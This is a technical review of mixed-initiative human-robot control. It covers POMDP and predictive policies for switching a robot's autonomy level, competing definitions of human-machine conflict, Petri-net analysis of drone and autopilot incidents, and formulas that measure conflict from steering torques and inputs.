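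Suppose the software's belief that the team is performing well starts at 90%, and it then gets four bad readings in a row. With the published probabilities for manual mode with alarms on, the belief falls to 80%, 67%, 54% and finally 40%. One bad reading changes little because the classifier, the program that produces the readings, gives a bad one 40% of the time even when the team is doing well. Updating the belief smooths the readings much as the running average in EMICS does, but the amount of smoothing depends on how reliable each reading is.

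### What the rewards imply

Angelotti and colleagues took the rewards from recorded missions:

| Team's performance | Manual, alarms on | Automatic, alarms on | Manual, alarms off | Automatic, alarms off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.741 | 0.493 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| Bad | 0.289 | 0.333 | 0.257 | 0.257 |

With alarms on, taking the robot away from an operator who is doing badly gains 0.044 fires per step, while taking it from one who is doing well loses 0.248. On these rewards alone, automatic mode is the better choice only if the probability that the operator is doing well is below about 15%.

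The full calculation also includes the risk that the mission ends early because the battery runs out or the robot overheats. For a team doing badly with alarms on, the estimated risk was 1.9% per step if the robot stayed in manual mode and 0.6% if it stayed in automatic. This difference accumulates over the 60 steps of a ten-minute mission, which strengthens the case for switching to automatic.

### Learning the policy from recordings

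The 2024 study used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. This suits work with people because experimenting on them is slow and a bad policy could be dangerous. The recordings came from 18 people who each played four missions while the mode and alarms changed at random every ten seconds. The random changes let the researchers see how operators performed in each mode, whether or not it suited them.

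The learning had four steps:

1. The researchers labelled every ten-second window from the top quarter of missions as good performance and every window from the bottom quarter as bad.
2. They trained classifiers to tell the two apart from key presses, gaze, heart activity and the state of the game.
3. They used the classifiers' error rates as observation probabilities, and estimated the transition probabilities from the middle half of the missions.
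4. They solved the POMDP with several discount factors, tried each resulting policy on 10,000 plausible versions of the model, and kept the one with the best median score.

The labels limit how the hidden state can be interpreted, because an operator in a high-scoring mission is labeled as performing well even in a minute when she is lost. The classifiers therefore measure how closely a moment resembles those in successful missions, which is not quite the same as whether the operator can drive at that moment.

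Angelotti and colleagues call the fourth step "risk-sensitive", but it relies on a median, which gives little information about bad runs. They chose a discount factor of 0.98, which had a median of 26.1 fires in simulation, against 25.1 for 0.99. At the 25th percentile, 0.99 did better, with 13.6 fires against 12.0, so a more cautious criterion could have led to a different policy.

The researchers also chose the states and rewards by hand. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes using old recordings to estimate how well the policy produced by each choice would perform, then choosing on that basis. The study tested this on a simple lunar-landing game and on data from people doing a NASA multitasking exercise.

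### The test with new people

Twenty-six new people then played four missions each, under four policies. The POMDP policy switched to automatic mode when the estimated probability of good performance fell low enough, and back to manual when it recovered. A simpler learned policy treated the classifier's readings as correct and left the robot in manual mode throughout. The other two policies were the random switching from the original recordings and permanent automatic mode. Workload and fluency (how smoothly people felt the interaction went) are median ratings.

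| Policy | Mean fires put out | Lowest score | Workload | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 17.9 | 4 | 61.2 | 4.0 |
| Always manual | 22.7 | 6 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| POMDP | 23.4 | 14 | 65.3 | 4.5 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 9 | 40.0 | 5.2 |

The POMDP policy scored significantly higher than random switching, but a robot that changes mode at random every ten seconds is hard to work with, so random switching is easy to beat. Permanent manual mode is a more informative comparison, and the POMDP policy's scores were not significantly different from it. The policy's lowest score was much better than manual mode's, which suggests that it may have helped people who struggled with manual driving, although each lowest score comes from a single mission.

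Never switching out of automatic mode gave the highest average score and the lowest workload. Angelotti and colleagues exclude this option from their main comparison because it left people with an easier task, and because operators in critical missions need to stay vigilant and in control. Those are good reasons not to use it in a real emergency, but it still did best on the measure the policy was supposed to maximise, the number of fires put out.

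The method may have missed this because the recordings contained automatic mode only in randomly interrupted stretches. Participants later reported that with permanent automatic mode they trusted the robot and could concentrate on the water pool. An operator who expects the mode to change at any moment can't do that, so the recordings probably understated the benefit of lasting automation.

The new participants also differed from the original ones, averaging only 17.9 fires under the same random switching, compared with 22.1. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.66–0.69 to 0.50–0.60. The average belief during a mission still correlated with the mission's score, but the correlation was only 0.33.

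Only the software could change the mode in these missions, which makes the system machine-initiated rather than mixed-initiative. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether operators would have accepted or overridden the switches. Angelotti and colleagues propose letting operators change the mode as one of the next steps.

### Other planners that model the operator

Earlier work from Toulouse was tested less extensively. Chanel and colleagues describe a 2015 planner for a target-search robot that treated the operator's availability as hidden, and a 2018 planner based on online plays of the firefighting game. The group had tested both only in simulation. A 2016 system was tested with volunteers, who helped robots identify targets while memorising digits. The volunteers did better at the memory task when the system used their gaze to judge whether they were free to help, and the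 robots' mission did not suffer. However, some of the system's settings were invented, including how accurately people and robots identified targets.

A planner can also change how much work reaches the operator without taking over the controls. In *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction*, Singh, Roy and Chanel had 13 people fly a simulated aircraft while answering requests from a team of drones. Every six seconds, the software used the person's current score and a workload estimate based on heart activity to decide whether to show or hold back the requests. The estimate was right about 65% of the time in the data used to build the model.

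With the planner, people flew better and reported less workload and effort, but their overall score, which included the requests, did not improve significantly. The experiment cannot show how much the POMDP or the heart data contributed, because fewer requests would probably make anyone's work easier and there was no condition in which the software held requests back by a simple rule or at random.

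*Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) bases the choice of who has control on what the operator is doing instead of her condition. A robot searching for disaster victims decides at each step whether to follow the operator's commands or take control. Its model includes her current behaviour (searching one area thoroughly or moving on), how much of the area the robot has covered, and whether it has found a victim. If she stays in an area she has already searched, the robot can take over and explore.

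The planner was tested on three simulated operators over 30 runs. The novice moved at random, the expert knew where all ten victims were, and the intermediate operator behaved like each of them half the time. The planner significantly improved the search for the novice and the intermediate operator. It rarely interrupted the expert and made no significant difference to the expert's results. Real operators are harder to tell apart than the simulated novice and expert, and they might also take control back.

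### Predicting trouble along the route

Model-predictive control uses a model to predict how a system will behave over the next few steps, picks the best plan, and repeats the calculation as the system moves on. Ramesh and colleagues used a version that predicts only one step ahead to choose a robot's level of autonomy. Their software divides the robot's route into stretches and predicts the robot's "health" on the next stretch for each level. Health is a score that combines several signs of trouble, and the software selects the level with the highest score.

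The predictions came from a table of average health in earlier simulations of clear ground, laser noise, uneven terrain, and the last two combined. The method treats each stretch separately and leaves out the penalty for switching described in the opening example. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that shorter stretches could lead to rapid changes of level and more conflict. In *Model Predictive Control of the Degree of Automation Optimizing Robot Health*, Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) had simulated a smoother alternative, in which the software adjusts the degree of automation instead of jumping between levels.

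In the human experiment, 14 people drove a simulated robot with each system while judging pairs of rotated objects. Either the person or the software could switch, and the researchers told participants that both had equal authority.

| Measure | EMICS | Predictive switcher | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 170.9 | 177.8 | No |
| Switches | 13.7 | 11.8 | No |
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 | Yes |
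| Share of time in autonomy | 64% | 55% | Yes |
| Time per answer in the object task (s) | 7.9 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Perceived workload | 50.0 | 46.7 | No |

Nine people preferred the predictive switcher, one preferred EMICS and four had no preference. Operators may have accepted more of the predictive switcher's switches because it acted before a problem became obvious. One operator said it made the same switches they would have made.

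However, the experiment gave the predictive switcher a big advantage. The researchers had programmed it with the location of each hazard on the route, while EMICS had to react to problems as they slowed the robot down. A real robot would have to recognise noise and rough ground with its own sensors. The study shows that good predictions can reduce conflict, but it did not test whether a robot can make such predictions itself.

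People probably answered more slowly in the object task because they spent more time driving. The switcher's predictions covered the robot and the terrain but not the operator's workload, so it would give her control on rough ground even if she was busy.

### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

| Method | What it needs to know about the person | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|
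| Flip-Team | How likely she is to override, how well she controls the system and what a transfer costs her | The plan relies on overrides that never come, or pays for transfers it doesn't need |
| Firefighting POMDP | How closely the readings track her performance | The robot leaves a capable operator's control or stays with a struggling one |
| Jiang and Odom's planner | What she is doing and how useful it is | The robot interrupts a careful search |
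| Predictive switcher | How well a typical operator handles each hazard | Control goes to someone who is busy or less skilled |

Small errors in an estimate can reverse a decision. In the opening example, a designer who believes that q is 0.2 expects the transfer to gain 2 units. If q is really 0.3, the transfer loses 1.3 units.

A POMDP can account for unreliable readings only if it has the right error rates. In the firefighting game, four bad readings lowered the software's confidence from 90% to 40%. With the error rates that Angelotti and colleagues later measured on the new participants, the same readings should have lowered it only to 67%. The software would have been much too quick to conclude that a team was doing badly, which is the more harmful mistake in this game.

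How much an error matters also depends on whether the operator can notice and correct it. She can override the predictive switcher at once, but only after recognising that it is wrong. The participant who preferred EMICS said it made "silly mistakes which are easier to identify and correct", whereas the predictive system's mistakes might be harder to detect.

Software can depend less on a model built from other people if it learns about the operator during the task. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a robot inferred how willing each person was to accept its help in a game where both sides had incomplete information and made mistakes. This improved team performance and trust in the paper's user studies. The results suggest that software can usefully estimate this kind of trait from a real person's choices during the task, although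 willingness to accept help is not the same as Flip-Team's override propensity.

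## What counts as a conflict between person and machine?

In the comparison of EMICS with the predictive switcher, an experimenter watched each run and counted the conflicts for control. Another observer might have reached a different count, because researchers define conflict in at least three ways, and an event that meets one definition often doesn't meet another.

*Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes a useful test case, an experiment in which a ground robot searched for targets and a remote operator took over the steering to identify them. While she was busy with a target, the experimenter triggered a battery warning, and the robot's safety procedure started driving it back to base. On her screen, the battery icon turned orange, the mode display changed from "manual" to "supervised", and a message announced the return to base.

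### Three definitions

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) uses the narrowest definition of conflict, mutual overriding. A conflict starts only if, after the robot first turns for home, the operator steers back toward the target and the robot turns away again. The definition sets no minimum number of overrides and no time limit, so someone has to judge each case. In the paper's experiment, the experimenters noted the conflicts they saw, and the participants said aloud when they felt one.

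In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) define conflict by goals instead. One agent is in conflict with another if one of the second agent's goals prevents the first from achieving its own. The return to base prevents the operator from identifying the target, so the conflict begins as soon as the safety procedure does, even if she has noticed nothing. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais add that incompatible actions are a conflict only if they or their consequences matter, for instance to the mission or to safety.

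An observer applying the goal definition has to know both goals and how long the battery will last. If the charge will last until the operator has identified the target and the robot has driven home, both goals are achievable and only their order is in dispute. Two operators in a follow-up experiment kept driving because they thought they had time.

The control-theory definition comes from *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016). As *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) quotes it, a conflict lasts as long as the human's input "is not consistent with the expected control input" of the machine. For example, a driver might take a different line through a curve from the one a driving assistant has chosen. "Expected" could refer to what the machine expects from the person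 or to what the person expects from the machine. On the first reading, the battery conflict begins when the operator pushes the joystick toward the target while the software expects a command toward the base.

Suppose the battery has too little charge for both goals. The three definitions then give different answers depending on what happens next:

| After the battery warning | Mutual overriding? | Blocked goal? | Unexpected input? |
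|---|---|---|---|
| The operator steers back to the target each time the robot turns for home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She lets go of the joystick and watches, annoyed, as the robot leaves the target | No | Yes | No |
| The target is on the way home, but the software has no plan to stop there | No | Yes | Not until she slows down |
| She agrees to go home but steers around the other side of a table | No | No | Yes |

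Conflict is easiest to recognise in a recording when it is defined as mutual overriding, but by the time overriding occurs, the robot has already wasted time and charge. Defining conflict by goals also covers an operator who gives way unwillingly, provided someone knows what she wanted. If conflict is defined by inputs, a computer can check for it continuously, but choosing a different route around a table counts as much as disagreeing about whether to abandon the target.

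Tessier and Dehais also explain how a design can make conflict possible before anyone acts. An agent may have access to a resource such as the steering, the right to take it from the other agent ("pre-emptability"), or a guarantee that the other agent cannot take it back. If both have only access, each has to wait for the other to let go. If both can pre-empt, they can take the steering from each other indefinitely. Tessier and Dehais call this competition, and a mixed-initiative system in which either agent can seize control at any time is always in it. A designer can prevent this by guaranteeing one agent's control, but while the guarantee lasts, the other agent cannot correct a mistake.

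### Five levels of conflict

Itoh and colleagues trace conflicts to five sources: intention, gathering information, interpreting it, deciding and acting. Any of these could set the operator and the software against each other over the battery:

| Level | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Identify the target | Bring the robot back |
| Gathering information | Looks only at the camera view | Reads the battery's charge |
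| Interpreting it | Takes the orange icon to mean "fairly low" | Calculates that the charge just covers the trip |
| Deciding | Will go home after one more look | Goes home now |
| Acting | Steers left around a table | Steers right |

The level of a conflict matters because each level needs a different remedy. Pointing out the battery icon helps an operator who has not seen it, but not one who would willingly lose the robot to find a victim.

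A conflict over information can produce opposite commands even when the goals are the same. Pizziol and colleagues give the example of two agents who both want an aircraft at 5,000 feet. The first estimates that it is at 6,000 feet and the second that it is at 4,000, so the first commands a descent and the second a climb.

The reverse can happen too, which is why a conflict of intention may leave no trace in the inputs. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, simulate a person and an automatic controller whose commands depend on how far each is from its own goal. For a robot on a straight line, a simplified version of their rule is

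speed command = gain × distance to the goal

where the gain is how strongly the agent reacts to distance. Suppose the target is 5 metres ahead and the base is 10 metres ahead in the same direction. If the operator's gain is 0.04 and the software's is 0.02, both command 0.2 m/s. Two metres later, the commands are 0.12 and 0.16 m/s, which could easily pass for a difference in driving style. At the target, the operator commands a stop and the software still commands 0.1 m/s. The conflict existed all along, but it becomes obvious only there.

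An observer who knew both gains could have worked out the goals from the first commands. But a person's gain is unknown and may change as she gets tired or more careful. An operator who is only watching gives no commands, whatever she thinks of the robot's plan. Varga and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulation by giving the controller the person's goal directly. They also warn that designers can specify only some conflicts in advance, and that the most dangerous may come from interactions nobody has modelled.

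### Conflicts in process plants

*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) proposes a shorter scheme for process plants, where an operator supervises an automatic controller. A conflict is a difference in what the two observe, how they interpret it or what they do. Typically, a difference in observation leads to a difference in interpretation and then in action. But the two can also interpret the same reading differently, or take incompatible actions without an earlier difference. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) keeps this three-part division.

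Wen measures a conflict of observation by subtraction:

difference = controller's reading − operator's reading

In this model, sensor faults and cyberattacks distort the controller's reading, while human error and sabotage distort the operator's. Suppose a reactor is at 80°C, but a faulty sensor shows the controller 70°C. If the operator has a separate thermometer, she reads 80°C and the difference is −10. If she relies on a display connected to the faulty sensor, she also reads 70°C, so the difference is zero. There is no conflict, and nobody knows that the reactor is too hot. The formula also requires a reading from the operator, so it cannot represent someone who has not looked at the battery icon.

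For actions, Wen compares the two sets of control commands in the same way. Interpretation is harder to compare because no instrument measures it directly. Wen suggests treating it as a choice from a fixed list of categories, such as whether a picture shows a helmet, and checking whether the person and the machine chose the same one. This works for recognising objects but less well for an operator who thinks a warning is probably nothing.

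Wen's scheme has no separate level for intention. That may be reasonable in a plant where the operator and controller work toward the same target temperature. The omission matters more for the search robot, where the operator and the software can have the same values for the charge and the distance home and still steer in different directions because only one of them has the goal of identifying the target.

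### Finding a conflict with a Petri net

A Petri net is a diagram for working out what a system can do next. Its "places" represent conditions, such as "flying phase 1", and its "transitions" represent events or actions. A token in a place means the condition currently holds. A transition can fire only when every place leading into it has a token and any event it depends on occurs. Firing removes those tokens and adds tokens to the places that follow the transition. The positions of all the tokens make up the net's "marking".

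Pizziol and colleagues used Petri nets to analyse a July 2011 flight of Ressac, an experimental drone. The three-phase plan was for the drone to fly to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma. One half of their net represents the software, and the other represents the human side, including the procedure shown at the ground station and the safety pilot's right to take over.

Normally, when the drone reaches alpha, the software moves to phase 2 and sends a message that moves the human half there too. The message takes effect only if the human half has a token in "autopilot". On the day of the flight, it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land the drone. On the way, he happened to fly it over alpha.

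| Event | Tokens in the software's half | Tokens in the human half |
|---|---|---|
| The drone heads for alpha | Phase 1, autopilot | Phase 1, autopilot |
| The safety pilot takes over | Phase 1, autopilot | Phase 1, manual |
| The drone passes over alpha | Phase 2, autopilot | Phase 1, manual |
| The rain stops and the pilot hands back control | Phase 2, autopilot | Phase 1, autopilot |

The software had no information about the safety pilot's switch, so it treated the pass over alpha as normal progress. Its message had no effect because the human half was in "manual". After the handover, the drone flew toward beta. The team had expected it to resume the flight to alpha, so they thought it was malfunctioning and began to panic.

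The transition from phase 1 to phase 2 in the human half of the net can now never fire. It needs the message about alpha, which the software will not send again because it has already left phase 1. Pizziol and colleagues treat this blocked transition as the formal sign of a conflict and call it a deadlock. The term usually means that nothing in a net can fire, but here the software's half continues as planned.

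They found the same pattern in an incident involving the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner. The pilot had set a target altitude, and the autopilot had begun to level off as the aircraft approached it. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off. The autopilot had already disarmed the function that could have restarted the levelling-off, so it could not switch to holding the altitude, and the aircraft climbed past the target.

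A designer can look for such problems before anyone flies by having a program work through the markings a net can reach and list the transitions that become blocked. The program can also look for "hidden" transitions, in which one agent changes state and the other cannot tell. Pizziol and colleagues suggest either making such a change a joint decision or informing the other agent. The search does not require a theory of what the pilots were thinking or a list of every possible misunderstanding. This is an advantage because the net's rules do not define "phase 1" on one side and "phase 2" on the other as an error.

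However, the method does not detect misunderstandings that cause no deadlock. In the failing battery case, the screen displayed a message about the return to base, so a simple net would move the human half to "returning" and show no deadlock. Yet most operators in the experiment did not understand what was happening. Pizziol and colleagues recognise that people can miss or misread a message, and they propose marking the person's state as uncertain, but someone still has to estimate what the person knows.

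A blocked transition can also be harmless, since a completed mission blocks the transitions that led to its end. Both published cases were already known to be surprises, so they do not show how many unknown conflicts the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

Mercier and colleagues instead model each resource with its own Petri net and define a conflict as any marking that should not occur. A "pre-emption" conflict occurs if two tasks hold the steering at once. A "destruction" conflict occurs if a resource disappears while a task is using it, for instance because hardware has failed. This version can detect that the operator and the return procedure are both using the steering, regardless of what she has noticed. But it would not detect the Ressac conflict unless the designer had thought to forbid that combination of phases.

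### A faulty tool or a bad teammate?

Matthews and colleagues argue that control theory covers too few kinds of conflict. When a person and an AI system disagree about whether an email is phishing, neither is steering anything, so a definition based on control inputs may not apply. Control theory also leaves out relationship conflict, the personal friction that researchers have long studied in human teams.

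Their own theory distinguishes conflicts by how the person thinks of the machine. Someone who sees it as a tool treats a disagreement as technical. For example, she may think it gives too much weight to spelling mistakes in the email. Evidence can settle that, or the two can compromise on a weight in between. Someone who sees it as a teammate may explain the disagreement with a story, such as that the machine is being obstructive or trying to take over her job. There is no midpoint between that story and the machine's account, so resolving the conflict takes dialogue, and she has to trust the machine's intentions as well as its competence.

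In the battery example, an operator who sees the robot as a tool might think it is underestimating the remaining charge, and the figures could change her mind. If she sees it as a teammate, she might resent being interrupted during her task, and the same figures might not help. Her joystick commands could be identical in both cases.

The criticism of control theory is fair when applied to the definition, but less so when applied to the rest of Itoh and colleagues' framework, which includes intentions and decisions. The framework still has no obvious place for resentment or status.

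The evidence for the theory is limited, and Matthews and colleagues call it preliminary. In one experiment they discuss, people judged threats in simulated city scenes with a robot that usually disagreed with them. The collaboration was worse when people could question the robot about its reasons or hear its "inner speech", a spoken account of how it reached its judgement, than when the robot gave a single explanatory message or stated its good intentions. The researchers had expected questioning and inner speech to increase trust and compromise.

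Matthews and colleagues suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and inner speech has had positive effects in more cooperative settings. A proper test would measure how people think of the robot before the disagreement starts. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need measures that separate the two views more clearly.

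### When disagreement is useful

Itoh and colleagues consider conflict undesirable when the human is right and desirable when the machine is right, because the machine can then warn or overrule the human. This view fits a machine that intervenes in a person's driving. In a mixed-initiative system, the person can also intervene in the machine's driving, and that override may correct the machine's error.

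Suppose the robot needs four minutes to drive home and the operator needs two to identify the target. If the battery will last ten minutes, she is right to override the return procedure, because the robot can do both with four minutes to spare. If it will last only five, the same override strands the robot. An observer cannot tell these cases apart from her commands alone. Even knowing the battery's charge is not enough to judge the override if the target might be a living victim, since a rescue team might willingly give up a robot to find one.

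Operators in the office experiment by Chiou and colleagues drove up to the hazard signs even though they didn't need to, since the researchers had placed every sign where the robot could see it from the centre of the room. In a collapsed building, some hazards might not be so easy to see, and the same detour could be well worth the time.

Matthews and colleagues point out that disagreement about a task can also help human teams if they handle it constructively. They note that operators often end a disagreement with automation by ignoring the machine, so they lose the benefit when it is right. Designing the machine to give way has a similar drawback. In the simulation by Varga and colleagues, the controller moves its goal toward the person's, and moves it faster when conflict is high. In the five-minute case, a robot with that rule would stop resisting the operator and help her run down the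 battery.

Repeated overriding is much harder to defend than a single override. While the robot turns back and forth, it gets no closer to the target or the base, and it uses up charge that either plan would need.

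## How is conflict measured from commands and motion?

A person's goal is harder to observe than her pushes on a joystick or steering wheel. Machine-side measures of conflict use only the commands, forces, motion and task performance that the machine can record. Most of them quantify the difference between what the person and the machine are doing at the same instant.

### Opposing torques

When a driver and a lane-keeping motor turn the same steering wheel, each applies a torque, or twisting force, measured in newton-metres (Nm). *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) measures conflict by multiplying the two torques whenever they point in opposite directions and exceed 0.2 Nm. If the driver applies 1 Nm to the left and the motor applies 0.5 Nm to the right, the conflict is 0.5.

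A driver who applies 2 Nm against 0.25 Nm also produces a product of 0.5, although she easily overpowers the opposing torque and the first driver does not. George and colleagues average the product over a whole drive of about 103 seconds, which hides further differences. Two seconds of struggle at 1 Nm on each side count about as much as 50 seconds at 0.2 Nm on each side, although the first could be an emergency and the second a driver who likes to sit slightly left of the lane's centre.

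The product is zero if both torques point the same way, so it misses the disagreement when a driver wants to turn sharply left but the motor is set to turn gently left. It can also be high when there is no disagreement. In *Resolving Conflicts During Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, Al-Saadi, Hamad and colleagues (2023) had people and a robot arm carry a box together. In a typical recording of the two heading for the same target, the person pushed in the direction of travel and the robot pushed against it. The researchers attributed this to the delay in each partner's reaction to the other.

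### Force against motion

Another approach is to compare the machine's force with the direction in which things actually move. *SoftNash* (2025), which concerns software that guides a hand-held stylus toward a target, adds up the energy the guidance spends working against the hand:

conflict energy = total over time of (guidance force against the motion × speed)

If the guidance pushes with 2 newtons against a hand moving at 0.1 m/s for three seconds, the conflict energy is 0.6 joules. A low total may mean that the guidance is cooperative, or that it hardly does anything. *SoftNash* therefore divides the energy by the total force delivered over the trial. For the same 0.6 joules, the result is 0.01 if the guidance pushed with 2 newtons for 30 seconds in total, and 0.05 if it pushed for only six.

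This measure misses conflict where the torque product is strongest. When the hand and the guidance push equally hard against each other, the stylus stands still, so the speed and the conflict energy are both zero. The measure also counts helpful braking as conflict, for instance when the guidance slows a hand that is about to overshoot.

Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, compare both agents with the motion. They multiply each agent's torque by the car's sideways velocity and average the product over a short window. A positive average means that the agent has been pushing the way the car is going. The two signs together give four states:

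| | Driver pushes with the motion | Driver pushes against the motion |
|---|---|---|
| **Car's motor pushes with the motion** | Driver leads and the motor agrees | Motor leads, and the driver is either following or resisting |
| **Car's motor pushes against the motion** | Driver leads and the motor resists | Neither is actively steering |

This is more informative than a single number because it shows whether the human or the machine is prevailing. For example, a lane change that the driver makes against the motor's resistance falls in the bottom left cell.

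The top right cell is ambiguous. The sensor measures the torque between the hand and the wheel. When the wheel moves a relaxed arm, the arm drags on the wheel, and the reading can look like that of a driver who is resisting the motor. Telling the two apart would require measuring the torque that the arm muscles produce, which Nishimura and colleagues say is difficult.

The thresholds are slightly below zero (−0.2 for the driver and −0.1 for the motor) to allow for sensor noise. As a result, a driver who takes her hands off the wheel, and so applies no torque, counts as leading in agreement with the motor. Nishimura and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the driver grips the wheel firmly, but it would matter in a real car.

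### Counting overrides

When control is traded, an obvious measure of conflict is how often one agent takes it from the other. In the traded-control mode that George and colleagues tested, the automation releases control when the driver's torque exceeds 0.2 Nm and begins to resume control once the torque has stayed below that threshold for more than a second. Each release counts as a takeover. Their shared-control mode has no such release, so they count a takeover each time the torque conflict rises from zero.

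The two modes define a takeover differently. A driver who pushes the wheel in the direction the car is already steering has taken over in the first mode but not in the second. Several pushes less than a second apart would probably count as one takeover in the first mode and as several in the second. In the simulator study, which also compared torque conflict with drivers' ratings, the 24 drivers made far more takeovers under shared control, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, but torque conflict did not differ significantly between the modes. Some of the difference in takeovers may come from the definitions. A designer comparing conflict in the two modes would get a different answer from each measure.

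For remotely operated robots, the equivalent measure is the number of switches between levels of autonomy. This partly reflects the operator's habits. In the simulated maze, Chiou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the number of switches in a person's operator-only run and the number in their mixed-initiative run, where EMICS could switch too. In the office experiment, where operators and EMICS came into conflict, the correlation was 0.47 and not significant. Chiou and colleagues take this as a further sign that the extra switches came from conflict. That is plausible, but with 16 people in one experiment and 12 in the other, the drop could be due to chance.

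The total number of switches did not predict slow runs in the offices either, although the number started by EMICS did. A better measure would count only switches that undo the other agent's last switch within a time limit. It would exclude switches by an operator who takes the joystick at every sharp corner and then hands the driving back. Researchers would still have to choose the limit. Chiou and colleagues suspect that the cycle takes several seconds, and if so, a limit of one or two seconds would miss much of it.

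### An index of conflict

Varga and colleagues combine two kinds of disagreement in one index and use it to decide how quickly the machine should give up its own goal. In their shared-control setting, the person's input u_h and the machine's input u_a are vectors, which have a direction and a size, such as an acceleration to the left. Vertical bars denote a vector's size.

The first part is directional opposition, which is about 0 if the arrows point the same way and about 1 if they point in opposite directions:

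opposition = ½ · (1 − (u_h · u_a) / (|u_h| · |u_a| + ε))

The dot between u_h and u_a is the dot product, which is positive when the arrows point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

The second part is effort mismatch, which is 0 if the inputs are equally strong and close to 1 if one agent does nearly all the pushing:

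mismatch = | |u_h| − |u_a| | / (|u_h| + |u_a| + ε)

Direction means little when both inputs are tiny, because sensor noise or a trembling hand could point the arrow anywhere. Varga and colleagues therefore compute the total energy of the inputs, E, and use it as a gate that shrinks the opposition when E is small:

E = |u_h|² + |u_a|²

gate = E / (E + δ)

They add the parts up into a score, s, and squeeze the score into a conflict index, c, between 0 and 1:

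s = 1 / (E + ε) + w_opp · gate · opposition + w_mag · mismatch

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In the paper, both weights (w_opp and w_mag) are 4, and ε and δ are both 0.01.

Suppose the person's input is (2, 0) and the machine's is (−1, 0), so the person pushes right twice as hard as the machine pushes left. The dot product is −2, which makes the opposition 0.998. The mismatch is 1/3.01, or 0.332. E is 5, so the gate is 0.998 and has little effect. The score is 0.200 + 3.982 + 1.329 = 5.511, and the index is 0.996.

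The yielding law moves the machine's goal, r_a, toward the person's goal, r_h, at every step:

new r_a = (1 − λ) · r_a + λ · r_h

λ = η · c, kept between 0 and 1

If λ were 0, the machine would keep its goal, and if λ were 1, it would adopt the person's goal at once. η sets the general pace.

### Testing the formula

The index gives a sensible value in the example above, but it is too high when the person and the machine agree. If both inputs are (1, 0), the index is 0.63, even though the opposition is almost zero and the mismatch is exactly zero. If both inputs are zero, the index is almost 1.

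The first term of the score, 1/(E + ε), causes this. With no input from either side, it equals 100, which is much larger than the other two terms. Since none of the three terms can be negative, the score is always above zero and the index always above 0.5.

The printed formula does the opposite of what the rest of the paper describes. Varga and colleagues introduce the energy term to reduce the effect of noisy disagreement when both inputs are small, and they report that the index "converges to zero" once the machine has yielded and the inputs have died away. A minus sign in front of the first term would make the formula fit the text, so the simulation may well have used one.

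| Person's input | Machine's input | Index as printed | Index with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The minus sign corrects the last row, but strong agreement still gives an index of 0.50, which is higher than the index for mild agreement. Subtracting a constant from the score would fix that.

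The problem in the fourth row is harder to fix. A person who passively lets the machine work gets an index of at least 0.993, about the same as a person who is pushing against it. The mismatch is nearly 1 because only one agent is active, and the opposition is 0.5 because an arrow of zero length has no direction. The thresholds of Nishimura and colleagues classify a passive driver as fully agreeing with the car, while this index puts her in almost complete conflict with it. She may be happy with what the machine is doing, but neither method measures what she wants.

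The mismatch can also arise when the person and the machine have the same goal but react with different strength. In the paper's simulation, the person reacts to a given distance from the goal about 40% more strongly than the machine does. If both were at rest one unit away from the same goal, the index would be 0.66.

Under the printed formula for the yielding law, the machine keeps yielding until it has adopted the person's goal. The simulation uses an η of 0.02 and steps of 0.025 seconds. With an index between 0.5 and 1, λ stays between 0.01 and 0.02, and the distance between the goals halves every 0.9 to 1.7 seconds, whatever the two agents are doing. Conflict can at most double the rate of yielding. When both agents are idle, the machine gives up its goal at the maximum rate. With the minus sign, yielding would nearly stop once the inputs became small, which makes more sense, although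 it would leave the two goals slightly apart.

### The simulation

The simulated robot is a point that moves on a plane. The person's goal is at (5, 0) and the machine's is at (5, 0.6). The robot weights their inputs equally.

If neither agent yields, the two end in a standoff. Given the published reaction strengths, the point should come to rest about 0.25 from the person's goal and 0.35 from the machine's, with the agents still pushing in opposite directions at about 1.8 each. The index there is 0.98, but the measure from *SoftNash* would be zero because nothing moves.

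When the machine yields, its goal moves to the person's, both inputs fade, and the conflict disappears. This doesn't show that the index was useful, because a machine that moved its goal by a fixed 1.5% of the remaining distance at every step, without using the index, would have ended up in much the same place.

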